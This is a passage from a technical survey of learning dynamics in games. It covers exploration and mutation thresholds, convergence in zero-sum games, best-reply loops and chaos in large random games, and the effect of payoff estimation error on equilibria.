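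In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, A's advantage is 3x − 2, and interior rest points satisfy

3x − 2 = T ln(x/(1 − x)).

As T rises, the stable rest point near all-A and the unstable one below it move together. They meet where the line touches the curve without crossing it, so their slopes are equal there. This requires 3 = T/(x(1 − x)), or T = 3x(1 − x). Substituting this into the rest-point condition gives

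3x − 2 = 3x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x)),

which has the solution x ≈ 0.878, and therefore T ≈ 0.321. At any higher temperature the only rest point is near all-B. A learner whose temperature rises slowly past 0.321 drops from playing A 88% of the time to 0.2%, and its average payoff falls from about 3.4 to 2.

For additive mutation, solving x(1 − x)(3x − 2) + μ(1 − 2x) = 0 for μ gives

μ = x(1 − x)(3x − 2)/(2x − 1).

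Between x = 2/3 and x = 1, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of about 0.107 at x ≈ 0.81. If μ is larger than this maximum, no rest point exists near all-A.

Under ε-greedy choice, if both learners favour A, each plays it with probability 1 − ε/2, and A remains the best reply only if that probability is above 2/3. The high-payoff outcome therefore disappears at ε = 2/3.

| Kind of noise | Critical level, coordination game | Critical level, stag hunt | Share of A just before and after the loss, stag hunt |
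|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T | 0.5 | 0.32 | 88%, 0.2% |
| Additive mutation, switching rate μ | 0.25 | 0.107 | 81%, 5% |
| Payoff-weighted mutation, q | 0.25 | 0.032 | 79%, 3% |
| ε-greedy, ε | 1 | 0.67 | 67%, 33% |

The critical levels in different rows are not directly comparable because they depend on the payoffs in different ways. Doubling every payoff doubles the critical T and μ but leaves the critical q and ε unchanged. Adding a constant to every payoff changes only the critical q. Rescaling the rewards while keeping the temperature fixed can therefore change how many outcomes learning can reach.

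### Two learners with different temperatures

Two separate learners with the same temperature have the same interior rest points in these games as a single policy. If only one of them explores, the high-paying outcome of the stag hunt survives at much higher temperatures. A partner who hardly explores keeps choosing A as long as the explorer chooses A more than two thirds of the time, which holds up to T = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. When both explore at the same temperature, the limit is 0.32, because each one's mistakes reduce the other's reason to choose A.

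Kianercy and Galstyan find that most two-action coordination games lose an equilibrium abruptly, as the stag hunt does, and that the remaining rest point corresponds to the risk-dominant equilibrium. That equilibrium can be the better one. In their own stag hunt, both players receive 6 for hunting stag together, which makes stag risk dominant as well as payoff dominant, so enough exploration removes the hare outcome instead. The gradual merging in the coordination game above is an exception that occurs only when neither pure equilibrium is risk dominant.

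Leonardos and Piliouras explain the abrupt loss geometrically. In the stag hunt, no quantal response equilibrium of a single policy lies between x = 1/2 and x = 2/3. B earns more in that range, and a softmax learner never plays the worse of two actions more than half the time. No continuous path therefore connects the equilibria near all-A to the one near all-B. In the battle of the sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the equilibria for different temperatures form one connected surface. Where the learners end up can depend on when and how much each one explores.

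Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that softmax learners always approach quantal response equilibria in potential games, with any number of players and actions and even if their temperatures differ. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever a player switches to a more profitable action. Team games with a shared reward are the simplest case. They simulated a random potential game with ten actions per player from 100 starting points. The learners settled at different outcomes when they explored little, but all reached the same nearly even mix of actions when exploration peaked.

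Exploration can also create an outcome. Kianercy and Galstyan found games with one Nash equilibrium in which softmax learners have three rest points, two of them stable. For example, suppose action 1 always earns the first player more than action 2, by 1.1 if the second player chooses action 1 and by 0.1 if the second player chooses action 2. For the second player, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2 if the first player chooses action 1, but 8 less if the first player chooses action 2. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose action 1.

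At T = 0.2, the learners may settle close to that equilibrium, or at a second rest point where the first player chooses action 1 only 62% of the time and the second player almost never does. The first player's exploration makes action 1 too risky for the second player. When the second player avoids action 1, the first player's mistakes lower its payoff by only 0.1 each, so they remain frequent. This second rest point disappears when T falls below about 0.1.

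Kianercy and Galstyan state that extra rest points of this kind require the players to have different temperatures. Both players in this example have the same temperature, but the equations depend only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so giving one player larger stakes has the same effect as lowering that player's temperature.

### Stopping the cycles in zero-sum games

Like additive mutation, softmax exploration turns the endless circling in matching pennies into an inward spiral. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, a small displacement from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−Tt), with T replacing μ. The equilibrium doesn't move, since an even mix already has the highest possible entropy.

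Kianercy and Galstyan use a more general argument for games with two players and two actions. They plot each learner's strategy as ln(x/(1 − x)). In these coordinates, the replicator dynamics preserve the area of any patch of starting points, while exploration shrinks it at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. If the learners cycled, the area inside their loop would stay constant, which the shrinking rules out, so they must settle. Yang and colleagues give a formal proof.

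This matters for larger zero-sum games because many standard learning algorithms cycle too. Follow the regularised leader (FTRL), for example, adds up what each action would have earned so far, then chooses the mix of actions that maximises expected earnings on those totals minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. With an entropy penalty, its continuous-time version is the replicator dynamics. In two-player zero-sum games, the learners' time-averaged strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but their current strategies may not. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, point out that averaging is computationally demanding in large games, and that old strategies distort the average when the game changes. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies converge.

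Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, add the additive-mutation bonus to FTRL. With an entropy penalty, the continuous-time learning dynamics are exactly the replicator dynamics with additive mutation. They prove that in any two-player zero-sum game, the learners converge to a single rest point for each choice of μ and c, even if the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. The proof tracks a measure of the distance between the current strategies and the rest point. The players' payoff terms in this measure's rate of change cancel because the game is zero-sum, leaving mutation terms that are negative everywhere except at the rest point.

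The distance shrinks exponentially, and the two players' possible gains from deviating eventually add up to at most 2μ. Reducing μ makes the final strategies more accurate but slows the guaranteed convergence. To avoid this trade-off, Abe and colleagues periodically replace the fixed mix c with the learner's current strategy, so the pull no longer draws the learners away from a Nash equilibrium once they reach it. In their simulations, the method converged faster than ordinary FTRL when learners saw every action's payoff. It also converged when they saw only the payoff of the action they took, while ordinary FTRL and an "optimistic" variant did not.

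DeepNash, the DeepMind program that reached expert level at the board game Stratego, uses a related method called regularised Nash dynamics. The method penalises the learner for moving away from a reference policy, lets learning settle, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. If the first reference policy gives every action equal probability, the first stage is the same as softmax exploration.

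In one version of matching pennies, the row player wins 2 from the column player if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, with no payment otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads a third of the time. With the penalty's strength fixed at 1 throughout, the first stage settles with the row player choosing heads 52% of the time and the column player 36%. The rest points of later stages spiral in towards the Nash equilibrium, and by the tenth stage the figures are 35% and 37%.

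The trainer still has to choose the strength of the penalty and how often to update the reference. Zhang and Stella argue that these choices are especially difficult if the payoffs are unknown or change during training. They replace the replicator dynamics with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics:

dx_i/dt = [r_i − r̄]₊ − x_i Σ_k [r_k − r̄]₊.

Here [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. An action that earns more than the average gains probability even if its probability is zero, so learning stops only at a Nash equilibrium, where no action earns more than the average. In zero-sum games, these dynamics converge without a temperature, a mutation rate or a reference policy.

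In a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs changed continuously, this method stayed close to the moving equilibrium, while the regularised replicator dynamics oscillated widely. Zhang and Stella also built a neural-network version for games with several moves and hidden information, and report that it outperformed the regularised method. Noise in the payoff estimates still causes an error. Their bound on this error is proportional to the noise's standard deviation. The dynamics respond to positive errors but discard negative ones, so actions with no real advantage keep gaining some probability, much as they would with mutation.

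Other methods converge without any exploration term. Optimistic methods, for example, adjust each update by predicting the next payoff from the latest one, but according to Zhang and Stella they perform worse when feedback is noisy. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) concludes that researchers now understand much better which dynamics converge in zero-sum games, but not how fast they can converge.

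### Where exploration fails to stop the cycling

Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, tested these ideas on agents that learn only from their own rewards. Their algorithm raises the probability of the chosen action in proportion to its reward and adds a pull of strength 0.05 towards a fixed mix of actions. They prove that, with small learning steps, it follows the replicator dynamics with additive mutation. It approached the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors games with three, five and nine strategies. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning did so reliably only with three strategies, and WoLF-PHC, another established algorithm, failed with nine. Their algorithm was slower in the easier games, and the others might have succeeded with different settings.

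All of these algorithms failed in a three-player version of matching pennies, where the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. They appeared to approach a repeating cycle instead of the even mix, which is the only Nash equilibrium. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, a small displacement from equilibrium grows like e^(t/4) without mutation. Additive mutation makes the equilibrium stable only if its strength exceeds 1/4, five times the strength in the experiment. The same threshold applies to the softmax temperature. Weak noise is enough to stabilise two-player matching pennies because small displacements there neither grow nor shrink without it.

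Two learners can also fail to converge if the game isn't zero-sum. Sato and Crutchfield simulated rock-paper-scissors with a forgetting rate of 0.01 and varied the payoffs for a tie. When the tie payoffs were 0.5 for one player and 0.025 for the other, the learners settled into a repeating cycle. When the payoffs were 0.5 and −0.365, their strategies changed chaotically.

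## Does learning in a large random game settle at all?

A count of equilibria can predict the outcome of training only if the agents settle at one of them. In large random games, learners who explore little usually settle if their interests agree, but often cycle or behave chaotically if they conflict. With enough exploration and small learning steps, learners always settle, though sometimes far from any Nash equilibrium.

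### When is a mixed rest point stable?

Two populations with two strategies each can have a rest point at which each population uses both of its strategies. Song and colleagues found that a quarter of these points are stable if individuals play both within and between populations, and that none are stable if they play only between populations. Both results follow from the signs of a few numbers.

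Let x and y be the shares of the first strategy in the two populations, and let f and g be that strategy's payoff advantage in each. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) f(x, y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y) g(x, y),

where f = a₁x + a₂y + a₃ and g = b₁x + b₂y + b₃. Both advantages are zero at the mixed rest point. Write X and Y for the values of x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) there. The point is stable if a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ is positive and Xa₁ + Yb₂ is negative.

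Reversing the sign of every payoff to one population reverses f or g but doesn't move the rest point. With normal payoffs of mean zero, a game is as likely as each of the three games we get by reversing f, g or both. Reversing only one of them changes the sign of a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, so two of the four games meet the first condition. Reversing both f and g turns one of those two games into the other and changes the sign of Xa₁ + Yb₂, so exactly one of them also meets the second condition.

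When each population plays only against the other, a strategy's advantage doesn't depend on the mix in its own population. Then a₁ and b₂ are zero, so Xa₁ + Yb₂ is zero, and a small disturbance either grows or circles the rest point. The same argument covers two separate learners with any number of strategies, because a learner's payoffs depend on the opponent's probabilities and not on its own. Only pure equilibria can be stable for such learners under the replicator dynamics without exploration. Over a third of large games with unrelated payoffs have no pure equilibrium, so those games have no stable rest point.

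Populations whose members also play among themselves nearly always have a stable rest point. In a million simulated games, Song and colleagues found an average of 5.5 rest points, of which 1.4 were stable. Exactly one stable rest point existed in 65% of games, two or more in 35%, and none in 0.7%. In one game with no stable rest point, the populations approached a cycle along the boundary, passing close to one unstable rest point after another. With three populations, the share of games with several stable rest points rose to 41%, and the share with none rose to 1.3%. Rest points at which all three populations mix existed in 9% of games and were stable in 1%.

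### Loops of best replies

If only pure equilibria can be stable, we need to know whether learners find them. The simplest model is best-reply dynamics, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current strategy. Karelas and colleagues represent a game with n strategies per player as a graph with 2n points, one for each strategy of each player. An arrow leads from each strategy to the other player's best reply. Every point has exactly one outgoing arrow, so any path eventually returns to a point it has visited and then repeats. If the repeating loop has two points, the players have reached a pure equilibrium, but if it is longer, they cycle forever.

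With unrelated payoffs, the mean number of loops is easy to calculate. There are n²(n − 1)²…(n − ℓ + 1)²/ℓ possible loops that use ℓ strategies of each player. Such a loop needs 2ℓ particular arrows, each of which is present with probability 1/n. Multiplying gives a mean of about

(1/ℓ) × e^(−ℓ²/n).

A large game therefore has an average of one pure equilibrium, 1/2 loops with two strategies per player, 1/3 loops with three, and so on. Loops much longer than √n are rare. The average total number of equilibria and loops grows like half the natural logarithm of n, and is about 2.7 for 100 strategies.

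Symmetric games have about 50% more loops than games with unrelated payoffs. Large zero-sum games have as many of the longer loops as games with unrelated payoffs, but hardly any pure equilibria, so best-reply play almost always ends in a longer loop. Common-interest games have none of the longer loops, because each switch raises the shared payoff and the players can't return to an earlier outcome.

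Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, derived the exact probability that two players reach a pure equilibrium from a random start. For large m, where m is the number of strategies each, it is about √(π/m). Their formula gives these values for unrelated payoffs:

| Strategies per player | A pure equilibrium exists | Best-reply play reaches one |
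|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 48% |
| 30 | 64% | 30% |
| 100 | 64% | 17% |

The gap widens because the players see little of the game before they start repeating themselves. The probability that they have not entered a loop after k√(2m) moves is about e^(−k²/2). With 100 strategies each, they enter a loop within 28 moves 86% of the time, so they usually miss an equilibrium elsewhere in the table.

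Players are more likely to settle on an equilibrium when they are less greedy. Karelas and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that if two players switch to any strategy that improves their payoff, not necessarily the best one, they reach a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. A player then has several possible moves from most outcomes, so the pair has ways to leave a loop.

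A little shared interest also helps learning settle in large games. In the earlier model in which the players' payoffs are identical in a random fraction p of outcomes, two players who follow best replies almost always reach a pure equilibrium as the game grows, for any fixed p above zero.

### The order of play

With two players, alternating turns and tossing a coin to decide who moves next lead to the same result, because a player who moves twice in a row has nothing to change the second time. With three or more players, the order of moves can determine whether play settles.

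Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three players and two actions each. If the players move in a fixed rotation, two of them keep switching actions, and play cycles through the same four outcomes forever. The third player would switch at one of these outcomes, which would end the cycle, but it never gets a turn there. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the third player eventually gets that turn, and play reaches the game's only pure equilibrium.

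When players take turns in a fixed order, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium approaches zero as players or actions are added. This probability depends mostly on q, the smallest number of combinations of opponents' actions that any player can face, and is roughly proportional to 1/√q. In simulations, games with the same q behaved much alike even when they had different numbers of players. By that rule, ten players with two actions each (q = 512) would reach a pure equilibrium about 8% of the time, as would two players with 512 actions each.

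When more than two simulated players moved in a random order, they almost always reached a pure equilibrium if the game had one, as about 63% of games did. Heinrich and colleagues also tried orders that repeat a random pattern. Longer patterns led to equilibrium more often, but the successful runs took more moves.

Amiet and colleagues proved that play in random order reaches an equilibrium in games with many players and two actions each. They proved that this still holds when payoffs can tie, as long as the probability α that two payoffs tie is below about 0.68.

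Whether play can reach every equilibrium is a separate question, with a threshold at α = 1/2. We can see why by counting the equilibria at which every player is indifferent between its two actions. No player gains by moving into such an equilibrium, so play reaches it only by starting there. With N players, each of the 2^N outcomes has this property with probability α^N, so the mean number of these equilibria is (2α)^N. As N increases, this mean shrinks to zero if α is below 1/2 and grows exponentially if α is above it. Games whose payoffs are +1 or −1 with equal chance are exactly at the threshold.

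For more than two actions per player, Heinrich and colleagues had only simulations and a conjecture. Karelas and colleagues report that Johnston and colleagues have since proved a result for games that have a pure equilibrium and more players than actions per player. In all but an exponentially small fraction of these games, best replies can lead from any outcome that isn't an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Players who best-reply in random order will therefore eventually reach a pure equilibrium, but if there are several, which one they reach depends on chance.

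### Do loops predict the behaviour of other learning rules?

Training algorithms change a policy gradually instead of jumping to a best reply. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested whether loops still matter for gradual learners. They drew 1,000 two-player games with 20 strategies per player and ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each. The rules included a simple form of reinforcement learning, the replicator dynamics, and fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies.

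Each game's score is the number of a player's strategies that lie on longer loops, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. A game with one pure equilibrium and one loop of two strategies per player scores 2/3. This score predicted how often learning failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75 for each of the six learning rules.

Loops become common as games grow and players' interests diverge. With 30 strategies and unrelated payoffs, 84% of games contain at least one longer loop, and the average score is 0.70, which agrees with the 30% success rate in the table above. With only ten strategies but a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games contain at least one longer loop.

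The score works better for groups of games than for single ones. Gradual learners who fail to settle seldom follow the loop itself, and their strategies typically vary chaotically. Some learners escape a loop because the second-best reply has nearly the same payoff as the best. In an example from Pangallo and colleagues, a player on a loop gets a payoff of 16 from the best reply and 15 from another that leads to a pure equilibrium, so a learner with some memory and imprecise choice may well drift there. Others settle at a mixed equilibrium, where best-reply play cannot settle. When the researchers set every best reply's payoff to 1 and all other payoffs to 0, the near-ties disappeared and the predictions became almost exact for every learning rule except fictitious play.

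### Softmax learners with limited memory

Galla and Farmer studied two softmax learners who discount past payoffs. Each player has N = 50 moves and keeps a score for each. In each round, every score loses a fraction α of its value and gains the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mixed strategy. The player then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score), where β is the intensity of choice.

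As explained earlier, α/β acts as the exploration temperature T, so a learner that forgets faster explores more.

The players' payoffs are normal and have correlation κ, which Galla and Farmer write as Γ. Their published paper distinguishes three regimes, which depend on the temperature and the correlation:

| | Opposed interests (κ < 0) | Shared interests (κ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High α/β | One stable rest point | One stable rest point |
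| Low α/β | Cycles or chaos | A great many stable rest points |

The borders are blurred in games of finite size, where two games drawn with the same settings may behave differently. Near κ = 0, repeating cycles are common.

In chaotic play, a move's probability may stay negligible for a long time, falling as low as 10^(−72), and then rise in a short burst during which the player uses it heavily. The players' total payoff also alternates between calm periods and periods of rapid change. The motion had the most independent dimensions when the correlation was about −0.6 and memory was long, which Galla and Farmer could not explain. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so a training run that is still fluctuating might eventually settle too.

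Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that every learning algorithm ends in chaos of this kind. They reason that a player could exploit a simple cycle by predicting the opponent's next move, but could never collect enough data to predict motion in many dimensions. The better-reply result above counts against the conjecture for games with unrelated payoffs. Most large games of that kind have a pure equilibrium, and players who switch to any better action almost always reach one. But those players must know which actions would improve their payoff, and the result doesn't apply to games with no pure equilibrium.

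### Where the exploration threshold comes from

For unrelated payoffs, a short calculation gives the temperature at which the single rest point disappears. The calculation follows the theory in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016), which holds for games with very many moves.

We measure payoffs in units of the standard deviation of a player's payoffs across its moves when everyone else mixes evenly. We measure how concentrated a player's strategy is by q = N Σ x_i², where N is the number of moves and x_i is the probability of playing move i. This equals 1 for an even mix and N for a pure strategy, so the player effectively uses N/q moves.

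Against an opponent with concentration q, a player's moves have payoffs with variance q, because the payoffs average over fewer opposing moves. Softmax choice divides these payoffs by T, so the logarithms of the player's probabilities have variance q/T². For normal payoffs, that produces a concentration of e^(q/T²). At a rest point both players are equally concentrated, so

q = e^(q/T²).

This equation has a solution only if T is at least √e, or about 1.65. At a lower temperature, when one player concentrates more, the other's payoffs spread out, which makes the other concentrate more too, and no level of concentration balances the two effects. Sanders and colleagues show that the rest point also becomes unstable at exactly this threshold.

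With p players, the variance of a player's payoffs is q^(p−1), and the threshold becomes

T = √((p − 1)e).

The same equations give the payoff a player loses by exploring this much. For unrelated payoffs, the table shows the effective share of moves in use at the threshold and an estimate of how much a player with 50 moves could gain by switching to its best one.

| Players | Threshold T | Effective share of moves in use | Gain from the best deviation |
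|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 37% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 61% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 78% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 5.21 | 90% | 3.2 |

If everyone played at random, the gain would be about 2.2. By this measure, the rest point at the threshold is about as far from a Nash equilibrium as random play, or farther. Two players still benefit from learning, since each averages 1.65 at the threshold compared with 0 under random play. With eleven players, the average is only 0.5.

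### More players

The threshold rises with the number of players, and Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. In two-player zero-sum games, any amount of forgetting makes learning settle if the steps are small. With three or more players, zero-sum games can be chaotic over a range of temperatures. Even the small three-player version of matching pennies needs a temperature above 1/4 for learning to settle. As players are added, the threshold for zero-sum games approaches the one for games with unrelated payoffs, so opposed interests no longer make settling easier.

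When players' interests are positively correlated, adding players enlarges the parameter region with many stable rest points. Learners in that region still settle, but which rest point they reach depends on where they started.

The effect of adding players depends on how payoffs are scaled. Suppose every entry in the payoff table has a standard deviation of 1, and each player has 50 moves. With two players, a move's payoff averages over 50 opposing moves, so payoffs against an even mix differ by about 0.14, and the threshold temperature is 0.23. With three players, the average covers 2,500 combinations, so the differences shrink to 0.02 and the threshold falls to 0.05. With more players, learning therefore needs more exploration relative to the payoff differences in order to settle, but at a fixed temperature, adding players to a game like this makes learning more likely to settle. The scaling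 in Sanders and colleagues' model suits games in which a player's choice still matters however many others take part.

The evidence for several players is also mostly theoretical. A game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs, which is too many to simulate. Sanders and colleagues ran games with two to five players, but cut the number of moves from 50 to 4 as they added players. The predicted threshold was accurate for two players and somewhat too high for five. Their stability calculation covers only games in which players' interests are unrelated or opposed. It shows where the single rest point loses stability, but not what replaces it.

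### A guarantee for games on networks

In the random games above, everyone's payoff depends on everyone else. In many systems, only a few neighbours affect each agent. A simple argument gives a temperature that guarantees convergence in such games, whatever the payoffs.

Suppose each player plays a separate two-player game with each of d neighbours, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. Let R be the most that a change in one neighbour's action can alter the payoff of any of the player's own actions. If every neighbour moves a probability δ from some actions to others, each of the player's payoffs changes by at most dRδ. A softmax learner responds by moving a probability of at most dRδ/(2T). If

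T > dR/2,

the response is smaller than the change that caused it, so disturbances die out as they spread. The game then has a single rest point, and softmax learners with small steps converge to it from any start.

The condition depends on the number of neighbours, not the total number of players, so a thousand agents in a ring need no more exploration than five agents do. For two players in the coordination game with payoff 1 for a match, the bound is T = 1/2, exactly the temperature at which the game's three rest points merge.

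For other games, the guarantee can require far more exploration than is necessary for learning to settle. In a two-player random game with 50 moves and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the payoffs of a single move typically span 4.5, so the bound on exploration is at least 2.25. That is about ten times the 0.23 at which the rest point of a typical large game with unrelated payoffs becomes stable. A trainer who used enough exploration to meet the bound would get almost random play.

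### Learning steps that are too large

Large learning steps can prevent settling even in games where gradual learning always converges. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies a large population choosing between two roads, each of which slows as more people use it. The agents use the same learning rule as Galla and Farmer's, and a fraction b of them take the first road at the Nash equilibrium.

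If the agents respond sharply to travel times, too many switch to the faster road at once and make it the slower one. With identical roads, the even split is stable only if the intensity of choice, multiplied by the total traffic, is below 4(2 − σ), where σ is the fraction of past experience that the agents forget each round. The limit is 8 with perfect memory and 6 if they forget half. As the agents respond more sharply, the rest point moves closer to the Nash equilibrium but eventually becomes unstable.

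Forgetting lowers this limit, so it doesn't help the agents settle, but it makes their behaviour more regular when they don't. When b is 0.4 and choice is sharp enough, agents with perfect memory behave chaotically, while agents who forget half their experience each round alternate between two states. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes similar instability in a population where half the agents learn three times as fast as the rest. The population settles when the overall learning rate is low and becomes unstable or chaotic as the rate rises.

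Step size may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about games that are close to zero-sum. Pangallo and colleagues found that softmax learners settled least often when interests were most opposed, but in Galla and Farmer's simulations of two-player games, learning settled most easily when the game was close to zero-sum. On the same payoff scale, Pangallo and colleagues' learners had an intensity of choice of 1, a hundred times the 0.01 that Galla and Farmer used, so they took much larger steps than the continuous-time theory assumes.

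## What changes when payoffs are estimated from matches?

The counts so far assume exact payoffs. In training, people have to estimate payoffs from matches, and a small error can add or remove an equilibrium. The exact equilibria of an estimated payoff table are therefore unreliable wherever the best reply is only slightly better than the second best. Approximate equilibria are more reliable, but a table may have many more of them.

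### Three meanings of random payoffs

The phrase "random payoffs" covers three situations. A theorist may draw a game once from a distribution and then keep it fixed, as in the random games above. An analyst may study a fixed game whose payoffs are known only with some error. Or the payoffs may change during play. Duong and Han review work on all three, and their examples of the second include biologists who estimate fitness tables from laboratory experiments on microbes.

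An empirical game also belongs to the second kind, because two policies have a definite average payoff against each other and each match gives a noisy sample of it. Training often involves the third kind as well, for instance when the trainer changes the environment, or when every match in a round uses a map that favors some policies. More matches reduce the error in estimating a fixed payoff table, but they don't stop the payoffs from fluctuating.

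### Payoffs that fluctuate during play

*Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (Kroumi, 2026) studies a large population in which most members, the residents, play one fixed strategy and a few mutants play another. The payoff table changes at random every generation, and players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Growth multiplies across generations, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm of the payoff, not the average payoff. For example, a strategy whose payoff alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 averages 1 but shrinks by a quarter every two generations.

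This can make a stable strategy unstable. One of Kroumi's examples is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie is worth 1, a loss 0.1, and a win 2.9 in good generations and 1.1 in bad ones. Good and bad generations are equally common. Residents play each move a third of the time, and mutants always play rock. Both types earn the same against a resident. Against a mutant, another mutant earns 1, while a resident averages 1.33 in good generations and 0.73 in bad ones. The resident's average across generations is 1.03, so residents would keep the mutants out if payoffs stayed at their averages. But against a mutant, another mutant earns 25% less than a resident in good generations and 36% more in bad ones, so the mutants spread. With fluctuations of this size, residents resist mutants only if a win is worth at least 2.15 on average.

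Fluctuations can also stabilise a strategy. In another example, players have two actions, and matching the other player's action gives a slightly higher payoff than not matching in half the generations and a slightly lower one in the rest. Every strategy has the same average payoff, so the share of mutants would never change if payoffs were fixed at their averages. When payoffs fluctuate, residents who choose each action with equal probability drive out any other strategy, although the mutants' share shrinks only about as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of generations.

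Instability can be just as slow to appear. In a third game, residents that choose each action half the time resist invasion by both pure strategies, but a mutant that chooses the first action 44% of the time can invade. In Kroumi's simulations, that mutant took about 13 million generations on average to reach a small share of the population.

Whether a learning algorithm behaves this way depends on its update rule. Under Galla and Farmer's softmax rule with perfect memory, the logarithm of a probability changes in proportion to the payoff itself, so whether a rare strategy grows depends on average payoffs. The rock players above would die out under this rule. Kroumi also cites work showing that stability depends largely on average payoffs when selection is weak, which corresponds to small learning steps. So for many training runs, the error in a fixed table is the more pressing problem.

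### How error changes the list of equilibria

Suppose an analyst estimates the four payoffs in the stag hunt, 4, 0, 3 and 2, each with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both players choosing A, the better outcome, remains an equilibrium if the estimate of 4 is above the estimate of 3. The true difference is 1, and the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the analyst misses this equilibrium about 8% of the time. Both players choosing B, the worse outcome, remains an equilibrium if the estimate of 2 is above the estimate of 0. The true difference there is 2, so the analyst misses that equilibrium only about 0.2% of the time.

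If the analyst estimates the two players' payoffs separately, an error in either player's estimates can remove the A equilibrium, and the chance of losing it rises from 8% to 15%. With one shared payoff table, four times as many matches would halve the standard error and cut the chance from 8% to 0.2%.

Estimation error also affects predictions of where learning ends. Learners who start with even odds move towards B, because B earns 0.5 more than A against an even mix. In 16% of the estimated tables, A appears to earn more, so the analyst would predict the wrong outcome.

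In other games, error adds equilibria. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. With the same error as before, cooperating looks like the best reply to a cooperator in 8% of estimated tables and, independently, to a defector in 8%. Exactly one of these mistakes occurs in 14% of estimated tables, which then have three equilibria instead of one.

The estimated tables have an average of 2.84 equilibria for the stag hunt, which has three under the true payoffs, and 1.29 for the prisoner's dilemma, which has one. If the errors were much larger than the payoffs, both averages would approach two, the mean for a random symmetric game.

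### Dilemmas with one uncertain payoff

With mutation, an error in a payoff can change the number of rest points even if it leaves the type of game unchanged. *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* gives exact formulas for social dilemmas in which one payoff is uncertain. As before, when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, while mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose S is known and T is normally distributed with mean T₀ and standard deviation σ.

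The condition for two rest points is the same as before: S(1 − q) + qT must be positive. The probability of this is

p₂ = Φ((T₀ + S(1 − q)/q)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In a stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma with a low mutation probability, there are three rest points if T is below

T₁ = [1 − 2q − q² − q(1 − q)S − 2√(q(1 − 2q)(−q − (1 − q)S))]/(1 − q)².

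There are three rest points with probability p₃ = Φ((T₁ − T₀)/σ) and one with probability 1 − p₂ − p₃. The formula for p₃ holds as long as q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q) is at most −S. For slightly larger q, a second range of T also gives three rest points. Once q reaches −S/(1 − S), there are always two or three rest points.

The table below uses S = −0.5 and σ = 1, with T₀ = 0.5 for the stag hunt and T₀ = 1.5 for the prisoner's dilemma.

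| Mutation probability q | Stag hunt: one, two, three rest points | Prisoner's dilemma: one, two, three rest points |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 69%, 0%, 31% |
| 0.1 | 45%, 0%, 55% | 81%, 0%, 19% |
| 0.25 | 34%, 16%, 50% | 34%, 50%, 16% |
| 0.5 | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 84%, 16% |

In the first row, the uncertainty changes the type of game. In 31% of cases, T falls on the wrong side of 1, which makes a stag hunt look like a prisoner's dilemma or the reverse. As q rises, having two rest points becomes more likely in both games. The probability of three rest points falls until q = 0.25, rises until q = 1/3 and then falls again. (The paper gives 0.29 as the first turning point, but its formula has its minimum at 0.25.) The rows with high q also have the problem with negative payoffs described earlier, because S is negative.

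Snowdrift and harmony games, where S is positive, always have two or three rest points under this model. Two is far more common, but becomes less likely as q rises. If S is the uncertain payoff instead, with mean S₀ and standard deviation η, the probability of two rest points is Φ((S₀ + qT/(1 − q))/η), which rises with q in all four games. For the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, S₀ = −0.5 and η = 1, it rises from 31% at q = 0 to 84% at q = 0.5.

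These formulas also show that mutation can make the count more sensitive to small errors. One example is the stag hunt with T₀ = 0.5 and σ reduced to 0.1. When q is close to zero, the cooperative outcome disappears only if T exceeds 1, which is five standard deviations above T₀. At q = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.62, and the outcome disappears in 12% of cases. Exploration during training probably has a similar effect, because it can also leave a good outcome close to the point where that outcome disappears.

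### What an accurate table guarantees

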